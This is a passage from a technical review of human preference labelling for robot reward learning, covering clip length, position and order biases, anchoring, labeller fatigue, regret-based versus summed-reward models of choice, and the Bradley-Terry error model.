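An experimenter could separate the two explanations by cutting two overlapping clips from one recording of a robot that stumbles and recovers. The stumble would come early in one clip and late in the other, and both clips would end with the robot walking steadily again. If people still judged the clip with the late stumble more harshly, forecasting would be an unlikely reason.

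Researchers can also tell people how to combine the moments of a clip into one judgement. For the double pendulum, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that being high for a while and then low was worse than staying at a middling height throughout. Kharyal and colleagues told their raters that an arm that stayed near its target was better than one that reached it several times and left again. Such instructions work against a bias towards judging a clip by its best moment, but neither study measured how well people followed them.

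### Why accuracy need not rise with length

Under the Bradley-Terry model, making clips four times as long can eliminate nearly all labelling errors. Suppose the robot earns 0.05 more reward per step in clip A than in clip B. After 30 steps, the returns differ by 1.5, and the model predicts that 82% of labellers will prefer A. After 120 steps, the returns differ by 6, and the prediction rises to 99.8%.

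This follows only if people add up every moment without loss. The table shows results under other assumptions, with the same gap of 0.05 per step. The second row includes the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. In the third, the labeller adds up all the moments but misjudges each one slightly and independently. In the fourth, the labeller compares the clips' average quality instead of their total.

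| How the labeller judges | Correct at 30 steps | Correct at 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 82% | 99.8% |
| The same, with 10% random answers | 79% | 95% |
| Small independent error at each moment | 82% | 97% |
| Average quality of the clip | 82% | 82% |
| Extra weight on the end (k = 0.9) | 62% | 62% |

In the third row, the total difference between the clips becomes four times as large, but the errors partly cancel, so their total only doubles. Accuracy still rises, though less than Bradley-Terry predicts. In the fourth, a slightly smoother robot looks slightly smoother however long the clip is, so length does not affect accuracy. In the last row, steps before the final few dozen count for so little that extra footage at the start does not help.

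Real labellers probably do a mixture of these things. If two robots differ only in that one stumbles now and then, a longer clip gives the labeller more chance of seeing a stumble, so accuracy should rise. If one robot is 4% faster throughout, a longer clip helps only if the labeller can see the growing gap in distance. Accuracy could fall once a clip contains more than people can remember. No published measurements seem to show how the accuracy of human labels changes with the length of robot clips.

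The question affects the learned reward as well as the number of errors. Suppose labellers judge by average quality and choose A 82% of the time at both lengths. The program correctly infers a gap of about 0.05 per step from the 30-step clips, but only a quarter of that from the 120-step clips, because it sums the gap over four times as many steps. This does little harm if all the clips are the same length, since the program rescales the learned rewards anyway. But if a project mixes short and long clips, the program will infer a larger gap from the short ones even when the difference in quality is the same.

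### The best length in simulations

Two groups of researchers have studied clip length with synthetic labellers, and their results seem at first to disagree. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports an experiment on 30 randomly generated grid-worlds with clips of 1 to 20 steps. The researchers counted the worlds in which the learned reward led to nearly the best possible behaviour. Longer clips gave clearly better results when the synthetic labeller compared summed rewards without error, but the benefit was smaller when its answers included Bradley-Terry noise.

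Clip length made little or no difference when the labeller judged by regret, which is how much worse the robot's choices were than the best available ones. This is plausible because such a labeller already accounts for the future when it judges a single step.

These comparisons used the same number of pairs for every clip length, so the labeller had twenty times as much behaviour to judge with twenty-step clips as with one-step clips. This took no extra labelling effort, but a person would have had to watch all of it.

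Assmus and colleagues instead fixed the total amount of footage. Their method trains a robot directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that the labeller adds up the rewards in a clip and then estimates how well the robot will do afterwards. With short clips, the verdict depends mostly on this estimate, which may be wrong. With long clips, it depends mostly on what the labeller saw, but the same footage yields fewer comparisons, and the returns of long clips vary more. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good the robot's policy is stays below

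[1 / (1 − γ)] · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

L is the length of a clip in steps, and N is the total number of steps the labeller watches. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes each reward count a little less than the one before. ν is the largest possible error in the labeller's estimate of the future. As clips get longer, the first term grows because there are fewer clips to average over, and the second shrinks because the future after the clip counts for less.

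For example, let γ be 0.99, δ 0.05 and ν 20, on a scale where the best possible policy could be worth 100. The limit on the error is then:

| Clip length | 100,000 steps watched | 1,000,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| 200 steps | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| 500 steps | 13.7 | 4.4 |

Clips of 200 steps are the best of the three lengths with the smaller amount of footage. With ten times as much footage, 500 steps is better because there are enough long clips to average over. The errors in the table are upper limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller, so the table is a guide to the pattern but not to the right number of steps for a real project.

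The same pattern appeared when Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running cheetah. They tried clips of 5 to 40 steps with six amounts of footage and averaged the results over 4,000 training runs. The best clip length increased with the amount of footage.

The two sets of results are compatible, and together match what Christiano and colleagues noticed with people. Longer clips are better for a fixed number of comparisons, but not always for a fixed amount of video. Real labelling falls between these two cases because people need some time for each comparison, plus more for each second of video.

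Both simulations leave out human limits on memory and perception. In the work by Assmus and colleagues, the labeller may misjudge what happens after the clip but takes in everything during it. If people forget or overlook more in longer clips, a third source of error grows with length, and the best clips for people are shorter than the formula gives. However, very short clips are hard to make sense of, which favours longer ones.

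The simulated labeller also answered far more questions than people could. With 20-step clips cut from 1,000-step runs, the set-up implies about 2,250 pairs of clips for each of 100 policy updates, with 50 answers per pair. A project with 700 human labels can cover much less footage, so the same formula favours short clips, as long as people can still tell what the robot is doing.

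## Anchoring, order effects and fatigue over a labelling session

When a labeller judges a hundred pairs in one sitting, each answer may depend on which side of the screen a clip was on, the previous pair, what the labeller saw at the start, and how tired the labeller has become. These effects are easy to confuse because they can all change the answer to the same pair, but each needs a different remedy.

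### Favouring one side

Position bias is a tendency to choose a clip because of where or when it appears. A labeller who sees no difference between two clips may press the key under their stronger hand, or pick the clip they watched first. An extra term in the Bradley-Terry formula describes this:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

Here d is the return of the left clip minus that of the right one, and b is the strength of the bias. If b is 0.4, the labeller picks the left of two clips with equal returns 60% of the time. If one clip's return is higher by 1, the labeller picks it 80.2% of the time when it is on the left and 64.6% when it is on the right, compared with 73.1% without the bias.

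The bias does most harm if one kind of clip always appears on the same side. If a program always put the newer policy's clip on the left, the reward model would overestimate the new behaviour by 0.4 points. Swapping sides at random prevents this but flattens the curve slightly. When the true difference is 1, the better clip wins 72.4% of the time on average, and the inferred difference is 0.96. A stronger bias flattens the curve more. With b at 1, the better clip wins 69.0% of the time and the inferred difference is 0.80. A program that records the sides can avoid the flattening by estimating b together with the reward. But the bias still decides some individual answers, and these remain as random errors if each pair gets only one label.

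Nobody appears to have measured b for robot clips. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) describes an online experiment in which people watched two robot movements in sequence and chose between them. The researchers randomised the order, which protects the result from order bias but doesn't measure that bias. In an experiment on aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. If the pairs were evenly matched, those shares would correspond to values of b from about 0.1 to 0.8, but this is only a rough guide because option A may sometimes have been better.

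The direction in which a robot moves may also affect judgments. *Directionality in Aesthetic Judgments and Performance Evaluation* cites an experiment in which 72 people who read from left to right rated videos of soccer goals. They rated goals that developed from left to right as stronger, faster and more beautiful, and people who read from right to left showed the reverse. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.62 for speed, where 0.14 conventionally counts as large. Mirroring both robot clips at random would remove such a bias, but swapping their sides would not, because each robot would still move in the same direction.

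A clip's position in a long sequence may also affect its score. *Start order and medal outcomes* found no significant link between starting order and final ranking in men's gymnastics finals, but cites earlier work in which women gained 0.01 to 0.03 points for each later place. In a final of eight, the last gymnast would gain at most about 0.2 points over the first. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem, because a labeller who grows more lenient during a session does so towards both clips in a pair.

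### Carry-over from the previous pair

A judgment can also depend on the one just before it. After a good performance, an average one can look worse (a contrast effect) or better (assimilation). One theory is that assimilation happens when the two performances seem alike, and contrast when they seem different.

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analysed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Olympic finals. Across each whole competition, the correlation between judges' scores and their previous scores was 0.04 to 0.29. This may not reflect assimilation, because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower on them, which in itself makes neighbouring scores similar. Within single rounds, the correlation was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of the eight events and zero in the other two, which suggests contrast.

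This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even unbiased judges would produce a correlation of about −0.14. A round has only eight dives, so once a high score is taken out, the other seven are lower on average. The divers also keep the same order in every round, so each event provides only one random order. The average correlation over the eight events is −0.21, which is not far from what chance would give. Kramer also cites two analyses of gymnastics, one of which found assimilation and the other no effect.

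Laboratory results on motion conflict too. In *Attractive and repulsive effects of sensory history concurrently shape visual perception*, people's estimates of motion direction shifted towards both the previous direction and their own previous answer, but *Motion direction biases around the clock* reports no reliable effect of the previous direction. In an early experiment cited in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, students gave mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones.

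No study of robot clips appears to have tested whether seeing one pair affects how people judge the next. A shift in the labeller's standards should do little harm. After two clips of a robot falling over, the next two may both look good, but the labeller still has to choose between them. However, an earlier pair may also change what the labeller looks for. Someone who has just seen a violent collision may watch the next pair for collisions and ignore speed.

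Labellers may also repeat or avoid the side they chose last. Suppose the last answer adds 0.2 to b if it was "left" and subtracts 0.2 if it was "right". With no other bias, the labeller would choose the left of two equal clips 55% of the time after a "left" and 45% after a "right". Researchers should check for this in each labeller's answers separately, because in pooled data, people who always favour the left will produce many runs of "left" that look like carry-over even when there is none.

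### First examples and displayed numbers

An anchor is a starting number or example from which people adjust too little. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

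People don't always anchor on their first score. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes a randomised trial in which some reviewers scored a paper that at first seemed worse than it was, and later revised their scores. Anchoring would have kept the revised scores below those of a control group, but the chance that a control score was higher than a revised one was 50.5%, where 50% means no difference.

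The first few clips could anchor a newcomer to robot labelling, because they have nothing else to compare with. However, some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed changed their criteria as they learned what the robot could do, whereas an anchored labeller would have kept the first standard. Their earlier labels still follow the old criteria, and a program that treats all labels alike will mix the old criteria with the new.

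Showing labellers the range of clips early may help. Lyu and colleagues designed FARPLS to begin with very different clips, and its users were more confident that their criteria covered the new situations in later videos. They rated this confidence 5.05 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.86 for people with ordinary videos. FARPLS also had charts and replay buttons, so the order of the pairs may not explain the whole difference.

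A number on the screen is a more obvious anchor. Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's return above it while collecting 400 answers from volunteers to compare two learning methods. They did not set out to measure whether the numbers influenced the answers. Suppose a labeller would choose the lower-return clip 62% of the time without the numbers, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.5. If seeing the numbers shifts the log-odds by 0.8 towards the other clip, this falls to 43%, and the labeller would usually choose the higher-return clip.

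Swapping the clips' sides does not prevent anchoring on a displayed return, because the number moves with its clip. Collecting more labels would not help either, since every labeller sees the same numbers. The labels would also agree more with the reference reward, so they would seem more accurate while reflecting less of the labellers' own judgment. In grid-world experiments, researchers have deliberately displayed such quantities to make people judge by them, but no published test seems to have done this with robot clips. A simple test would be to show one group the true returns, a second group no numbers, and a third group the two returns swapped between the clips.

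Anchoring also affects ratings when items are presented side by side. *SAM Audio* (2025) reports that people gave a sound recording a lower score when they heard it beside a better one. This does no harm in a comparison, because the labeller only has to say which of the two is better.

### Beliefs about what the robot can do

An example at the start can also change what labellers expect of the robot. A car that drives fast along a cliff may reach its destination sooner, but a labeller who doubts its steering may prefer the slower route inland.

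Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with clips of a simulated car. Before labelling, one group watched the car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error.

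People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clip more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The result is less certain than the p-value suggests. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covered 46 from each group, using only answers in which people said they were extremely confident. The introductory video may have affected who felt that confident, which would make the comparison unfair. The crash may also have worked by reminding people of danger in general, rather than by changing their view of this car. Their written comments suggest that they thought worse of this particular car, but an experiment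 with a crash by an unrelated car would separate the two explanations better.

Such a belief can be correct. If the trained robot will be clumsy, a labeller who prefers the safer clip is giving good advice. Dandekar and colleagues illustrated this with a synthetic labeller in a grid-world where the robot could fall off a cliff. The robot moved at random some of the time, and the labeller either assumed the robot had perfect control or knew the true share of random moves. The table shows the average return after training.

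| Share of random moves | Labeller assumes perfect control | Labeller knows the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Knowing the truth helped when the robot was very unreliable, but at 10% the overconfident labeller produced the better robot. Correct beliefs therefore had a modest and inconsistent benefit in this test.

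Showing labellers a complete run at the start gives them context that short clips lack, but a single flawless or disastrous run may bias all their answers. It would be better to show a few typical runs of the current policy and replace them as the policy improves.

### Fatigue and boredom

Tired labellers have more lapses of attention, which are as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones. If someone guesses on a fifth of the pairs, a tenth of their answers will be wrong even where the better clip is obvious.

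Three of the twelve people Lyu and colleagues interviewed reported boredom and mental exhaustion after labelling 36 pairs, which took about 15 minutes on average. One called the work "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left. In the larger experiment, with 105 different pairs and ten repeats, people who watched ordinary videos rated their boredom at 4.95 out of 7.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, for whom labelling is harder. They watched videos of a real mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen. A full set of comparisons required 153 answers, but participants gave about 41 within the 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds. They found comparing videos much more demanding than describing their wishes freely, which took about six minutes. The longer session may explain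 much of that difference. The workload figures don't show whether the later answers were worse.

Speed is an ambiguous sign of fatigue. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people spent less time per pair as the session went on, which could mean practice or carelessness. The opposite happened in a small pilot for *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), in which people rated videos of screen interfaces twice. With 18 clips, sessions became longer and ratings varied less towards the end. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) found no significant change in time per page between the two halves of a session of about 20 minutes, in which 100 people judged clips of gesturing animated figures. Another 30 had failed the attention checks, so inattention can be common even in a session too short for much fatigue.

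No published study of robot clips seems to show how accuracy changes over a session. Many sessions are too short to reveal a change. Tung and colleagues, for example, asked only six questions per task and, to avoid tiring people, limited the number of methods they compared.

Fatigue may also cause systematic errors. *Let Them Be the Judge of That*, a study of dressage judging, describes how judges fall back on simple cues when a task exceeds their capacity. A tired labeller might similarly start choosing whichever robot is faster. Their answers would be quick and consistent, so checking response times and retest consistency would not detect these errors.

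### Repeated and reversed pairs

Randomising the order of clips prevents carry-over and fatigue from always affecting the same ones, but tired people still make errors, which make the labels less informative. When the robot trains during labelling, its later behaviour can't be shown at the start of the session, so people who label throughout will be most tired when they judge its best movements. Shuffling also can't remove the effect of a displayed return or an introductory video that everyone has seen.

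Showing a pair again with the sides exchanged reveals position bias. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used this design with people who compared texts, showing 15 pairs for each instruction and another 15 with the order reversed. A labeller who goes by quality should choose the same clip both times, and so change sides. If the formula above holds and the two answers are independent, the bias can be calculated from the cases in which the labeller stuck to one side:

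b = ½ · ln(number of "left" twice / number of "right" twice)

The difference in quality cancels out, so a researcher doesn't need to know which clip was better. With b at 0.4, about 36 of 100 pairs of equal clips would get "left" twice and about 16 would get "right" twice. If one clip in each pair were better by 3, only about 7 pairs would get "left" twice and about 3 would get "right" twice, so close pairs are the most useful for this test.

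Repeating a pair without swapping the sides would not reveal a bias toward one side. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), an AI model that compared edited videos gave the same verdict on 83 to 87% of pairs when it judged them again in the same order. Reversing the order showed that appearing first gave a video an advantage of 17.7 percentage points, more than the 12.1 points from content.

Repeats in the same order are better for detecting fatigue, provided that researchers report how consistency changes over the session. Lyu and colleagues spread ten repeats over each session but reported only overall consistency. With 21 people per group, the first five repeats and the last five would each provide 105 answers, enough to detect a drop in consistency of a little over 10 percentage points.

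A labeller who changes an answer late in the session may be tired or may have adopted new criteria. Showing the same pair once early and twice late can distinguish the two. If the criteria have changed, the two late answers should agree with each other but differ from the early one. If the labeller is tired and guessing, the late answers will often disagree with each other.

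## Whether people score what happened or how well the robot chose

A labeller who is alert, unbiased and consistent can still give answers that look like mistakes. Programs that learn from these answers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher return. If a labeller instead judges which robot made better use of its situation, some careful answers will contradict the returns, and the program will either treat those answers as noise or distort the reward to fit them.

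### Three accounts of a preference

Each account gives every clip a score and assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher score. The accounts usually turn the difference in scores into a probability with the same logistic function, so they differ only in what the score measures.

The first account is summed reward, which is the return used so far:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step of the clip and r_T is the reward for the last.

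The other two accounts also need a measure of how promising a situation is. Write V(s) for the total reward that the best possible policy would earn on average from situation s until the task ends. The change in expected return is then

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + V(end) − V(start)

where "start" and "end" are the situations in which the clip begins and ends. A robot that started in a hopeless position and improved it can get a good score even if it earned little during the clip.

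Regret judges the robot's decisions. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that the robot would earn on average if it took action a in situation s and acted perfectly afterwards. Then

regret = sum over all steps t of [V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the action the robot took. Each term is the amount that the robot gave up by not choosing the best action, so a perfect clip has a regret of 0. People prefer the clip with less regret, so the score is minus the regret.

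Suppose a wheeled robot loses 1 point every second and earns 10 points when it reaches its charger. In clip A, it starts two seconds' drive from the charger, waits two seconds, then drives there. In clip B, it starts ten seconds' drive away and drives straight towards the charger for four seconds.

| | Clip A: starts near, dawdles | Clip B: starts far away, drives well |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 6 | −4 |
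| V(start) | 8 | 0 |
| V(end) | 0 | 4 |
| Change in expected return | −2 | 0 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

Almost all people will choose A if they judge by summed reward, but 88% will choose B if they judge by either of the other accounts. A program that assumes summed reward will misinterpret a choice of B. Both clips last four seconds, so their returns differ only by the 10 points for reaching the charger. A label for B therefore trains the reward model to put less value on the robot's goal of reaching the charger, even though the labeller was judging the driving.

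When every action has a certain outcome, the change in expected return equals minus the regret, so the two accounts agree. They can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot arm can place a part carefully for a certain 6 points, or throw it at the bin for a 20% chance of 10 points. The throw is worth only 2 points on average, so its regret is 4. But if a clip shows a throw that lands, its summed reward is 10 and its change in expected return is +4, compared with 6 and 0 for the careful placement. Both measures therefore rank the successful throw above the careful placement, even though the throw has higher regret.

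### How people chose in a grid world

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed the regret account in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One of their examples compares two clips of cars. In the first, a car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends. In the second, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any points, yet most people would probably prefer its driving.

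They tested the accounts on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, where a delivery van moved one square at a time. The van lost 1 point for each move, or 2 on brick, and 50 for hitting a sheep. It gained 50 points for reaching the destination, and it also gained a few for coins and lost a few for roadblocks. People learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving the van. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long.

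The researchers collected answers from 143 people online. They excluded 58 who did poorly on a test about the task and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

Regret predicted these answers better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. A loss of 0.57 means that regret typically gave the chosen answer a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs for which regret and summed reward predict different answers, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

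Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. When the researchers fitted the weights freely, the final position counted almost as much as the reward earned during the clip, and the loss fell to 0.55. The starting position mattered less, so people seem to have judged by something between regret and a simpler rule that ignores where the van started.

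The choice of account mattered most when there were few answers to learn from. With about 90 or fewer, a program that assumed people judge by regret more often learned a reward that made the van drive nearly perfectly than a program that assumed they judge by summed reward. With about 180 or more, both programs always succeeded. In simulations on 100 other grids, synthetic labellers followed each account exactly. With 30 answers per grid, regret led to nearly perfect driving on 83 grids and summed reward on 73.

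### What the labels can reveal in principle

Knox and colleagues also proved that regret-based labels are enough to recover the best behaviour. The proof assumes unlimited answers about every pair of clips of a given length, from a labeller who chooses the clip with less regret more often than not. Clips without regret then rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in every situation. Any reward that reproduces all the answers must rank the same clips highest, so the best behaviour is the same under that reward as under the labeller's own.

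Labels based on summed reward do not always show which action the robot should choose. Suppose it can choose a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should take it. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the average would be −0.5 and the robot should choose the safe action. But a labeller who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss in both cases, so the robot can't learn from the labels whether to gamble. Random errors can help if they become rarer as the difference in reward grows, because the error rate then indicates how large the prize is.

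Labels on clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward, even when the labels contain errors. If a program learns +1 per move instead of −1, it will predict the same choices between those clips, but the van will avoid its destination and collect points forever. Knox and colleagues therefore added pairs in which one clip ended early. Without those pairs, the program that assumed people judge clips by summed reward produced a van that did worse than one moving at random. The problem does not arise when every run has the same fixed length, which is common in research on learning from preferences.

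The proof gives little indication of how many labels a real project needs. It also assumes that the labeller can recognise the best action and that the program uses the right account of how people judge. Regret takes a lot of computation, because the program has to work out the best possible behaviour again each time its estimate of the reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated the best behaviour with a set of ready-made policies, which is feasible for a van on a grid but much harder for a walking robot.

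A labeller's mistaken belief can also cause a program that assumes people judge by regret to infer the wrong goal. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a labeller who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly thinks that it can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. The labeller therefore prefers the robot that goes left. If the program's model of the grid correctly has no such passage, the program will infer that the labeller values the left edge for its own sake.

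Their alternative adds the labeller's own estimate of the future to the summed reward, and the program learns that estimate along with the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same account. In a simulation by Marklund and Van Roy, the program learned the same reward from two synthetic labellers that had the same goal but different beliefs. But this took about 15,000 comparisons on a grid of only 25 squares, far more than the few hundred that many robot projects collect. The program learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the estimates of the future then cancelled out.

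In Assmus and colleagues' account, the labeller also estimates what happens after the clip but, unlike in the regret account, does not need to know how a perfect robot would behave. This seems more realistic for someone who has watched a robot for two seconds.

### Getting people to judge by a chosen account

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people's choices towards a given account instead of looking for the best-fitting one. Most of their experiments used the same delivery grid, and they again taught everyone the rewards first. The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended account scores higher, with and without each kind of steering.

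| How the researchers steered people | Intended account | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught people to use it | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Taught people to use it | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught it, then changed the task | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
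| Taught it, then changed the task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed only the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changed only the question, task with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Changed only the question, task with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's summed reward, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. Each display brought people's answers much closer to the account it was meant to encourage, and the rewards learned from those answers led to nearly perfect driving more often. But part of the gain may come from the choice of clips. Pairs in which one clip ended early, where answers are probably easier to predict, made up over 40% of the answers in each group that saw numbers but only 21% in the group that didn't.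 A real project couldn't use this method, because it would need to know the reward already.

The second experiment removed the problem with the clips by giving every group the same 500 pairs. Ten people learned to calculate the "score so far", which is the summed reward. Another ten learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both clips in a pair started from the same square, so ranking them by the biggest possible final score is the same as ranking them by regret. People practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and then answered a question that named the quantity they had learned. Each trained group's choices matched the score it had learned more closely than the control group's choices did.

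But only the regret training improved the learned reward. People trained to use summed reward followed the rule well, yet a program that assumed summed reward often failed to learn good driving from their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected the zero-point problem, since few of these randomly generated pairs included a clip that ended early. When they added 50 such pairs with synthetic labels, the results improved, so the original clips had not contained enough information.

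The same program learned good driving from the labels of people trained to use regret, even though it assumed they judged by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers a possible explanation. If people judge by regret and the program assumes summed reward, it learns to score each action by how far that action falls short of the best one. A robot that maximises these scores can behave well where it learned them, but if its destination moves, turns that have become correct may still score low.

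### Why regret training did not carry over

In practice, people would have to learn an account on one task and apply it to another. In the third experiment, participants trained on the delivery grid and then compared clips of a spaceship travelling to Earth, a task with different rewards. Training in summed reward carried over well, but training in regret did not change how closely participants followed the regret account.

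Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think people were tired from learning a difficult calculation and then a second task. Summed reward takes only addition, whereas regret requires finding the best route from the end of each clip. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for those trained in summed reward. They also rated their skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0.

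An average of 2.4 is close to "very easy", so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. The control group already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time, and no group in any of the experiments exceeded 76%, so there may have been little room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention this possibility, and they suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people already came close to doing so.

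The learned reward still improved after regret training, which is odd if the training had not brought the labels closer to the regret account. The improvement could be chance, because each group had only ten people and the researchers judged the learned rewards by eye from performance curves, without a statistical test.

### Changing only the question

The easiest way to steer people's answers is to reword the question. In the fourth experiment, with nine people per group, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. Both rewordings improved the learned rewards.

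The last experiment added tunnels that carried the van to a random exit, so good decisions could have bad results. The two questions about decision-making did not significantly increase agreement with their intended accounts, and neither did a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The new question was meant to favour the change in expected return, but it significantly shifted people towards regret. The wording of a question clearly affects people's answers, but even specialists who chose the wording by vote could not predict its effect.

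The significance tests in these small experiments treat every answer as independent, although each person gave about 50 answers. One unusual person could therefore shift a group's result, and the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. In the second experiment, the researchers also dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret.

The most consistent result comes from the control groups, which received no steering. In all four experiments without chance, their judgments matched regret more often than summed reward, by 7 to 15 percentage points.

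### Whether steering changes what the labels measure

If a researcher tells people how to judge, the labels may reflect how well they follow instructions rather than what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that such steering changes only how people express their reward function in a choice, not the reward function itself. They also checked whether the training had simply taught people more about the rewards. If it had, the trained group's answers should have fitted both accounts better, but they generally fitted only the intended one better.

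This answer is convincing for the grid world, where everybody had learned the same reward and the researchers could check the result against it. Also, no question is neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to decide whether to judge the outcome or the decisions, so two people who want the same thing may answer differently. A more precise question could remove that disagreement without changing what either person wants.

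With real robots, the answer is less convincing. Many labellers work out what they want while they watch, as in the study by Lyu and colleagues, so asking about immediate outcomes could change their criteria as well as how they express them. Researchers would also have no known reward to help them detect the change. Even in the grid world, people did not fully accept the summed-reward rule. After training, they rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule, so some of their labels probably went against their own judgment. That does no harm if the program is given the rule they followed, but such labels aren't evidence of how people naturally judge robots.

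### Robot motion

No published study appears to have compared these accounts using people's judgments of continuous robot motion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave robotics to future work. Cost is one obstacle. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most research on robots and human preferences simulates the labels from a known reward because real ones are expensive. Simulated labels can't show which account describes people, because the programmer chooses which account they follow.

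The labels that Cao and colleagues collected for a simulated arm are also a poor test. The researchers assumed that people do not judge by return alone, but their volunteers saw each clip's summed reward on the screen. In the grid world, people's judgments agreed much more closely with the summed reward when it was displayed.

People may judge robots differently from a van on a grid. Anyone can count squares to a destination, but few people know how quickly a four-legged robot could recover from a slip. A labeller who judges the robot's decisions may compare it with a dog, and so penalise it for not doing something its motors can't do. But people can easily see whether a robot is about to fall, so they may well take its prospects into account.

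Researchers could test this directly with a simulated walker. In one clip, the robot would start badly off balance and recover very well. In the other, it would start out walking steadily and then make an avoidable stumble. If the robot still covered more ground in the second clip, summed reward would favour that clip, while regret would favour the recovery. Researchers could estimate the best possible recovery by training a policy on the reference reward. They would also have to tell people what that reward measures, because otherwise a preference for the recovery might only show that people give balance more weight than it has in the reward.

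## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about human error

People's answers vary whether they judge clips by return or by regret. A program that learns from these answers needs a rule for how often a labeller will choose the clip they value less, and most programs use the Bradley-Terry model. The model assumes that each clip has one value, that the chance of an error depends only on the difference between the two clips' values, and that all labellers are equally careful. None of these assumptions is quite true of people, but some of the failures matter much more than others.

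### Where the formula comes from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the same thing makes a slightly different impression each time a person looks at it. The person compares the two impressions of the moment and picks the stronger. If the impressions vary in a bell curve around a true value, then

P(A over B) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the logistic curve instead in 1952.

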